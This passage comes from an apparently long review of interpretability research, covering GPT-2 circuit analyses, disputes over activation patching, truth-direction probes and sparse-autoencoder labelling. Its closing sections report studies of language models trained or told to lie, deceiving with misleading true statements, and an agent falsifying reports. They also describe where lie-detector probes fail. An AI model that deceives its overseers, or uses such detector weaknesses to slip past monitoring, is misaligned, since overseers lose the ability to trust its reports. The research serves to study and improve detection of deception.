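incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

The score was small when *K* was a random set or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst sets found scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was within 0.1 of the full model's performance. This was closer than the full circuit, even though random removals easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. The 87% therefore shows that these heads can do most of the task, but it is weak evidence that the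 list of heads is right.

The circuit led to a successful prediction. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" raised the share of sentences on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%.

### From negative name mover to copy suppression

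Oddly, the negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the loss from confident mistakes in training. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two heads, L10H7, on ordinary web text and found that it had a more general role.

GPT-2's attention head L10H7 suppresses a predicted repeat of an earlier word, whether or not the repeat is correct. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is the correct answer but is already in the sentence, so L10H7 lowers that score too.

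McDougall and colleagues first sampled predictions that got worse when L10H7 was removed, drawing from the 5% on which the head had the greatest effect. In 80% of the sample, the head was suppressing a repeat. Judging the head by its largest effects has the same weakness as naming an image unit from its strongest images, so they also examined the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. For 95.7%, the head attends more to an earlier copy of the predicted token than to any other token.

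They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression and calculated

effect explained = 1 − *D*<sub>kept</sub> / *D*<sub>removed</sub>

*D*<sub>removed</sub> is the average change in the model's predictions when the head's direct contribution to the output is replaced by its average. *D*<sub>kept</sub> is the average change when the head can only suppress strongly predicted repeats. If these were 0.100 and 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the head's effect. The measured share on web text was 76.9%.

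This figure covers only the head's direct contribution, which accounts for most of its effect on the quality of predictions. The test also reuses the head's own attention weights, so, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge, it does not explain when or how strongly the head suppresses a repeat. Even so, few claims about a component's role have been tested on such a wide range of text.

The original observation was correct, but "name mover" was too narrow, because L10H7 treats nearly every kind of token the same way. The hedging idea may also be partly right, because removing the head's direct contribution turned the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This change could, however, be a side effect of suppressing repeats.

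### When other heads compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. By that measure the name movers hardly matter. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Contribution to the logit difference | Normal run | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.0 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −1.0 | 0 |
| Backup heads | +0.2 | +1.9 |
| Everything else | +1.3 | +1.3 |
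| Total | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The name movers contribute 3.0, but removing them lowers the total by only 0.3 because other heads compensate for the remaining 2.7. Researchers call this self-repair. In the table, the negative heads account for 1.0 of the 2.7, or 37%. McDougall and colleagues put the real share in GPT-2 small at 39%.

The two kinds of head compensate in different ways. Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when they are not. Negative heads have less to suppress once nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so self-repair does not require components that exist as spares.

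Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. The model compensated for the removal of many later-layer heads, but imperfectly, so removing them still had a small, noticeable effect. A head's direct effect in a normal run is therefore a better estimate of its contribution than the effect of removing it.

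### The dispute over patching a direction

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda looked for a single direction that carries the position the S-inhibition heads pass on. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. In the feed-forward layer after the S-inhibition heads, they found a direction along which patching reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. But patching the entire layer did not reduce it at all, and Wang and colleagues had found no important role for that layer.

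Their explanation is the dormant pathway described earlier, which a tiny network illustrates. For an input *x*, the network has three hidden values, *h*<sub>1</sub> = *x*, *h*<sub>2</sub> = 0 and *h*<sub>3</sub> = *x*, and its output is 2*h*<sub>2</sub> + *h*<sub>3</sub>, which equals *x*. The first value has no influence on the output, and the second could influence it but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1. Patching *h*<sub>3</sub> changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Now take the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores *h*<sub>3</sub>:

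(1, 0, 1) + [(4, 0, 4) · *v*] *v* = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. The patch used a difference in *h*<sub>1</sub> to switch on *h*<sub>2</sub>, which no input ever does. Someone looking only at the output could not tell this patch from one on the value that normally carries the signal.

In GPT-2, the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the feed-forward layer's output, and the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar test, where its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they accepted it as genuine. They also replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The same mechanism could explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them.

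In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion". They closely reproduced Makelov et al.'s results but disagreed about what those results mean.

Their first objection is that the test can reject a good explanation. In the tiny network, the part of the *h*<sub>3</sub> direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so *h*<sub>3</sub> itself looks like an illusion. With the vector rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, patching gives the full output of 5. But the misleading direction *v* then passes the test too, because every direction that can affect a single output has the same effective part. The tiny network is too simple to show whether the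 test works in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the feed-forward direction reflects a failed search rather than a misleading success, because it changed the model's preferred name in only about 4% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this job, so one that shifts the logit difference by almost half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' own results illustrate the problem with counting only changed answers. No direction in any single head of layer 8 changed an answer, although that layer contains two of the S-inhibition heads, so either those heads have no role or the measure misses partial contributions.

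Their objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so training may have fitted it only to produce that answer.

### What remains in dispute

The remaining disagreement is about directions that have an effect when patched, even though patching the whole layer has none. Wu and colleagues allow that a network may contain two real pathways that cancel out, so that patching only one reveals its effect. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible for every layer where such directions appear. The experiment with random weights supports their view, since random weights contain no learned pathway.

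*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on either view. It proves that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. If patching one direction lowers the logit difference by 46.7% and patching the whole layer raises it by 8%, patching the rest of the layer must raise it by about 55%. DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective rewards ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted has an inflated effect, since patching the whole stream gave 123.6%. The size of that effect is therefore not extra evidence for the direction, though the direction may still be correct.

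It is less clear how often hidden pathways mislead researchers in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) modified four language models to include pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81–100% of the successes of distributed alignment search (DAS) went through the more detectable kinds of planted pathway. But in unmodified GPT-2, only 0.3% of DAS's successes on the name task relied on unusual activity in later neurons.

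This result is only partly reassuring. When patching succeeded through the wrong mechanism, the detector caught 80–94% of cases in which individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of neurons was abnormal. The result is also limited because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had already judged less prone to the problem than the inside of a feed-forward layer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats dormant pathways as one case of a wider problem, in which patching puts a model into states that ordinary inputs never produce.

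### Moving a head's role to another prompt

Quirke's June 2026 stress test separates four claims that a label such as "name mover" can combine: necessity, readability by a probe, repair when the head's original activity is restored in the same prompt, and transfer of the operation to a different prompt. The time-addition head discussed earlier passed the first three tests but did not transfer addition, which was typical. In the eight cases that Quirke highlights, each a head or a small set of heads, restoring activity over the prompt repaired 82–104% of the damage, but none transferred an operation. Five had almost no effect or the wrong effect in the new prompt, and the other three had effects similar to those of the control patches.

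Quirke ran two positive controls to check that the method could detect a transferable state. For the first, adding a known function vector to prompts that left the task open raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task, which is closer to what the failed transfers attempted. For the second control, Quirke trained three small transformers to add and subtract. One developed a compact state for the operation, and inserting it raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. Both controls used the residual stream, so neither shows that the method would detect a transferable operation in an attention head. The full test also didn't cover every combination of model and problem type.

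None of this tests GPT-2's name circuit directly. Wang and colleagues included a similar control in their position experiment by comparing altered positions with altered names, and the circuit passed. But the experiment moved activity only between sentences of the same kind, so it supports a role in this task and not a general ability to track repeated names.

### One behaviour, several possible circuits

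Even a well-tested circuit depends on choices researchers make in finding it. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in short, artificial logic proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one that had 75% of its weights held at zero.

Whether the two models appeared to share a circuit depended on how Sheng and Fu compared them. The models' ten most important heads overlapped heavily, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Suppose 40 heads tie for the last seven places in each model's top ten. A rule that always takes the lowest-numbered heads picks the same seven in both models, so the rule alone produces an overlap of 70%. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was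 low and sometimes close to chance.

They point out that the name task involves a similar choice. Which heads appear necessary can depend on whether researchers swap the two names or change the sentence template. Wang and colleagues' 87% also depends on the replacement they used, which was average activity on three-name sentences. Another replacement could give a different figure or a different list of heads.

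### Why this label changed

Shared code, a small public model and overlapping authors could all have helped researchers move from the label "negative name mover" to "copy suppression". Wang and colleagues released their code and identified each head by number, so later researchers could test the same head. GPT-2 small takes little compute to study, which made it practical to check L10H7 against the whole vocabulary. Arthur Conmy was an author of both papers, and Neel Nanda, who supervised the second, had commented on the first.

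However, these conditions are not enough to settle a disagreement. The dispute over directions also concerned GPT-2 and used public code, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda commented on a draft of the reply, but the two sides still disagreed about what their similar numbers meant. Knowledge neurons also came from a public model. Copy suppression may have been easier to accept because it explained the old observation instead of contradicting it, and because Wang and colleagues had offered hedging only as a guess.

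Other labels from the same circuit have changed meaning without being challenged. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes S-inhibition heads as suppressing the wrong answer. This fairly summarizes their eventual effect but omits the original claim that they redirect the name movers' attention. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 that goes further, describing these heads as lowering the subject's score at the output. In Wang and colleagues' account, the heads that directly lower a name's score are the negative name movers, and the name they lower is usually the right one. GPT-5 also credited the circuit to Anthropic, although its discoverers worked at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

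## Truth directions and lie detectors

A language model can write something false even when its activations contain enough information to recognise the falsehood. Researchers therefore began looking for a "truth direction", hoping a probe that reads it could serve as a lie detector. But a probe that separates true statements from false ones could be tracking truth, what the model believes, what some speaker believes, or an intent to deceive. It is hard to tell which from simple facts such as "Denver is in Colorado".

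### Finding a direction without labelled truths

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without any statements labelled true or false. It has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and save the model's activations at the end of each.
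2. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This normalisation should remove the difference between the two words, leaving the difference between a true statement and a false one.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, *p*<sup>+</sup> for "Yes" and *p*<sup>−</sup> for "No", and minimise the average over all pairs of

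   loss = [*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>)]² + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)²

4. Answer each question with the average of *p*<sup>+</sup> and 1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>.

The consistency term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term pushes one of them towards 0, because otherwise the probe could give 0.5 to everything. For the question about cats, some possible outputs are:

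| *p*<sup>+</sup> ("Yes") | *p*<sup>−</sup> ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The last row implies that cats are not mammals, yet its loss is as low as the first row's. Because the loss is the same for a probe and for one that gives the opposite answers, Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy. This uses a little information from the test labels and means no probe can score below 50%.

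CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labelled answers. In *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, Huben (2022) soon objected that the four-point gain over asking directly was small.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with wrong answers to other questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This shows that CCS does more than reproduce the model's answers. It is weaker evidence that the model represented the right answers while giving wrong ones, because starting with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the errors.

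The method appealed to people worried about models that contain information their outputs leave out. Human raters cannot check every claim made by a model that has information they lack, so training on their judgements may teach it to produce answers they find convincing. A probe trained on human labels could fail in the same way. Burns argued in a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models …" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), that a method without labels treats questions people can answer the same way as questions they can't, so its success on the first kind is some evidence about how it does on the second.

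Burns also wrote in the post that the paper had not shown that models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, that CCS can separate those beliefs from what a human would say, or that CCS works on an actively deceptive model.

### What else satisfies the loss

The case for CCS rested on the idea that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can be consistent in the same way. Let *h* be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a probe gives *p*<sup>+</sup> = *h* and *p*<sup>−</sup> = 1 − *h*. The consistency term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though it wrongly answers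 "yes" to "Are cats reptiles?" and "no" to "Is 22 + 59 = 81?"

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They ended each prompt about a film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of its probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When the prompt instead included a remark such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

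In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it didn't include her opinion on the text being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies while doing well on other topics. Two simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the direction of greatest variation) and clustering, still gave mostly correct answers.

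Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may not have represented Alice's opinion. In the version with the explicit remark, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. Probes trained on labels also worked well in all the experiments, so the models still represented the right answer, but CCS had failed to select it.

The consistency term may add little to CCS's accuracy. In Burns and colleagues' results, CCS scored 71.2%, while PCA, which has no consistency term, scored 70.1% on the same pairs of statements. Most of the success therefore seems to come from comparing paired statements.

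In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used simpler pairs, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On LLaMA 30b, their CCS probes reached a low loss but only 50–57% accuracy. One probe gave an average probability of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not". This probe had a hidden layer, which could exploit differences that remain after subtracting averages. A linear probe could not easily do the same, though Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes for the other versions they tried.

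In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) found that untrained, random probes were about 75% accurate on some easy datasets, partly because of the two-way scoring. Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Twenty such directions were almost equally accurate, which made it doubtful that CCS had found the truth direction.

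A co-author of the CCS paper replied that Roger's results were useful and mostly right, but that twenty directions need not represent twenty features. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1). Each entry then classifies every statement correctly, so all three give the same answers. Roger's data fit this explanation, because removing the single direction between the average true and average false activations reduced accuracy to about 50%. This argument does not apply to Farquhar's experiments, because Alice's opinion and the correct answer classify the same reviews differently.

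Burns had expected this problem and suggested that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and then choose from. Farquhar and colleagues consider this unlikely, since representing what many groups and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text. Nobody has settled this by counting such features in a large model.

The exchange was cooperative. Burns commented on a draft of Farquhar's paper. Levinstein and Herrmann also criticised the supervised probes of Azaria and Mitchell, who gave them code and data. Looking back in early 2024, one alignment researcher considered CCS a valuable demonstration that simple methods could make progress, but not a promising technique in its original form.

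Laurito and colleagues (2024) tried to repair it in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Their method sorts the pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, which should remove a distraction like "Banana" if the clusters happen to follow it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), including Roger, then tested a range of methods on more realistic distractions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Most methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even though the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct.

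None of the methods performed reliably well, including those that combined CCS with labelled easy examples. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, many were at least as confident about the opinions as about the maths. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would most want to use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

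### The geometry of truth

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements labelled true or false. The title of their 2023 paper says that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying", although the probes were trained only to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on other topics were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

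In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied this problem using simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They read the activations of LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters at the full stop, where the models collect information about the sentence, much as they do with sentiment. Their preferred direction, *θ*, is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, as in the steering example.

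In the two larger models, probes trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. This held for every method tested, including CCS, so Levinstein and Herrmann's failure with CCS does not extend to all models and data.

Marks and Tegmark also explained why negation could reverse a probe. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, one for truth and one for close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China":

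| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China (true) | 1 | 2 |
| Beijing is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 |
| Beijing is not in Spain (true) | 1 | −2 |
| Beijing is not in China (false) | −1 | 2 |

Training on the first two rows gives *θ* = (2, 4). The true negated statement then scores 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and the false one scores +6, so the probe gets both wrong. Training on all four rows gives *θ* = (2, 0), because the associations cancel out, and every statement gets the right sign. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues developed a similar account with two directions and reported that it held in several model families, which encouraged talk of a "universal" truth direction.

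Whether the reversal appears depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures the reversal with the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 is a perfect reversal. Probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4–10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, the probes generalised well to negated statements.

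To test whether the probes might have learned something about wording, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains classifiers on short word sequences alone. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, such a classifier was 50% accurate on negated statements about Spanish words, while Marks and Tegmark's probes had been 96% accurate in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Wording therefore cannot explain the probes' transfer from cities to Spanish words.

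Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements was harder. The probes were only 7% accurate in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the larger one. The wording classifier scored 0%, presumably because a sentence that begins with a high number tends to be true in the first set and false in the second. So a probe can be very accurate on one kind of statement without tracking truth in general.

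To see whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark added *θ* to the activations for false statements and recorded whether the model then called them true. They measured

effect = (*D*<sub>shifted</sub> − *D*<sub>false</sub>) / (*D*<sub>true</sub> − *D*<sub>false</sub>)

where *D* is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If *D* is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and adding *θ* raises it from −0.8 to 0.56, the effect is 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. That was the effect they measured on Spanish words in the 13-billion-parameter model, using a direction trained on plain and negated statements about cities. A probe trained by ordinary logistic regression had an effect of only 0.33.

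However, a direction that separated likely text from unlikely text, with no facts involved, had an effect of 0.70. The true Spanish statements are nearly always the likely ones, so this experiment cannot cleanly separate truth from likelihood. Datasets such as the negated statements, where true sentences tend to be unlikely, provide better evidence. Probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance on those datasets.

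Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a reason why a model would develop a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so recognising whether a text has been accurate so far helps to predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line. Training to predict text would presumably also favour representing what a particular kind of author believes.

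Marks and Tegmark defined truth as the factual accuracy of a statement, excluded deception and obedience to instructions, and acknowledged that they could not separate truth from "commonly believed". They also warned that their results might not apply outside the LLaMA-2 family. Papers that repeat the label do not always include this last warning. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), for example, credits Marks and Tegmark with showing the structure "across model families".

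### Truth, belief and other speakers

A model's statement can have the four properties in different combinations:

| What the model writes | True? | Does the model believe it? | Does the character it voices believe it? | Intent to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer about Denver | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A misconception it absorbed in training | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The earth is flat", when playing a conspiracy theorist | No | No | Yes | No |
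| "The brakes are fine", when selling a faulty car | No | No | No | Yes |
| "It passed its last inspection", a true but misleading remark about the same car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model's beliefs differ from the truth only when the model is mistaken. Levinstein and Herrmann use three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to judge whether an internal pattern represents truth and so counts as a belief. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and the pattern must be able to be wrong. A probe can find a pattern that meets the first condition but not the second. Similarly, if an investor's uncle always picks losing stocks, the investor can forecast well by reversing the uncle's tips, but the forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs.

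Marks and Tegmark's probes show that the information is present in the model's activations, and their interventions are some evidence that the model uses it. Their datasets provide little evidence about the third condition because they chose statements that the models were very likely to know. A good test would use statements the model gets wrong and check whether the probe's output matches the facts or the model's mistaken answers.

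Truth and a speaker's belief are easier to separate. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could still recover the correct answer when the model gave Bob's wrong answer. This is encouraging for supervised probes, but a model trained to give wrong answers for one name may keep the two answers more distinct than an ordinary model does.

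Results from role-play are less encouraging. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality. Many probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. When the answers come from different characters, a probe could succeed by recognising the character, such as a conspiracy theorist, instead of the false answer. The paper, co-written by Bürger, who had helped develop the account with two directions, describes current lie detectors as "far from reliable".

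The last row of the table is a problem even for a perfect truth probe. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some open models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A probe that tracks only truth should classify these statements as honest.

### Deception probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on the contrast between honest and deceptive instructions, a contrast closer to the behaviour of interest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that these probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.999 on kinds of strategic deception absent from their training data. But it also cites two 2026 studies in which probes scored about 0.37 on average, worse than chance. One study tested models told to deceive, and the other tested models after reinforcement learning.

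*The Truth Was Never Gone* offers an explanation for scores below chance. When a model answers every training question honestly, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. When the model deceives, the two are opposites, and a probe that learned to detect the model's intended answer gives reversed scores. Probes trained only on compliant answers scored close to 0 on deceptive ones. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts, with randomised answer codes, reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer. They also succeeded on a model that had learned to deceive through rewards and answered falsely in every deception trial. In these experiments the model still represented the truth, but the probes trained only on compliant answers had learned to detect something else.

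This remedy requires examples in which researchers know that the model is deceiving, and those are hard to obtain. Liars' Bench, a dataset described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This is a sensible way to rule out honest mistakes, but it covers only lies that the model was told to tell.

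In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to lie and checked in their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. According to an accompanying post, most earlier models trained to lie do not meet this standard. Cooney tested two activation probes, a detector based on output probabilities, and a detector that read the model's reasoning. Across 31 models instructed to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the models trained to lie, the probes and the output-probability detector did much worse. The detector that read the model's reasoning stayed strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney notes that this was partly because the check had favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

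A narrow choice of tests can hide such failures. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* points out that researchers often validate lie detectors on data closely related to the training set. *Telling FIBS* (2026) is more favourable, describing probes as effective at detecting sabotage and unspoken deception. Its probes learned from examples labelled as falsehoods, so they test whether detecting falsehood is enough to catch deception and do not detect intent directly.

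Even a probe with an excellent AUROC may miss most deception at a usable threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to 1%. If one report in 1,000 were falsified and these rates held for whole reports, the 2% setting would produce about 57 correct alarms and 2,000 false ones per 100,000 reports.

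The agent in this test was Google's Gemini, but the probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed a record of Gemini's actions. The probe may therefore detect falsification from the record, as a human reader might, but it has no access to what Gemini believed or intended.

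## Machine-written labels for sparse autoencoder features

A researcher who looks for a truth direction chooses the property first and then searches for a direction that matches it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead extracts thousands or millions of directions from a model's activations, and someone then has to work out what each one means. There are too many for people to study one by one, so a language model usually writes the labels.

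### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to deal with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) names superposition as a possible cause. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A high-dimensional space can hold a great many directions that are almost perpendicular, so the features interfere little as long as few are active at once.

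An SAE is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into an activation *f*<sub>i</sub> for each feature, and its decoder rebuilds *x* by adding up the features' directions *d*<sub>i</sub>:

*f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) = max(0, *e*<sub>i</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>i</sub>)

*x̂* = *c* + Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) *d*<sub>i</sub>

In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training adjusts the vectors *e*<sub>i</sub> and *d*<sub>i</sub> and the constants to minimise the average of

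loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) ‖*d*<sub>i</sub>‖

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The sum penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to use few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither measures whether a person can understand a feature or whether the model uses it.

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, one that is 3 for words beginning with "s" and one that is 4 for words about size. "Silver" gives (3, 0), "tall" gives (0, 4) and "short" gives (3, 4). An SAE with the directions *A* = (1, 0), *B* = (0, 1) and *C* = (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild "short" perfectly in two ways:

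| Active features for "short" | Squared error | Total activity | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* at 3 and *B* at 4 | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| *C* at 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

Training favours *C* because it penalises one active feature less than two. Feature *A* is then active on "silver" and other words beginning with "s", but not on "short". Labelling *A* "words beginning with s" would therefore be accurate for most such words, but not for "short".

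### How a language model writes and scores a label

The usual method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), who applied it to neurons. It has three steps:

1. One language model, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, call the explainer, reads passages together with the neuron's activation at each token. It writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
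2. A language model that sees only the description predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some test passages.
3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

A wrong label can get a perfect score if the test includes no words that expose the mistake. For example, an invented feature has an activation of 10 on any word that starts with "coff", and the explainer labels it "coffee". On the words "coffee", "river", "Monday" and "the", the predicted and actual activations are both (10, 0, 0, 0), so the score is 1. If the test also includes "coffin", the actual activations are (10, 0, 0, 0, 10) and the predictions are (10, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the score falls to 0.61.

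Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's announcement reported that more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly and people still wrote better ones. It also warned that the labels describe only which inputs activate a neuron. A neuron that activates on full stops would get the same label whether it makes the next word start with a capital letter or counts sentences.

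### Anthropic's features and the cautions attached to them

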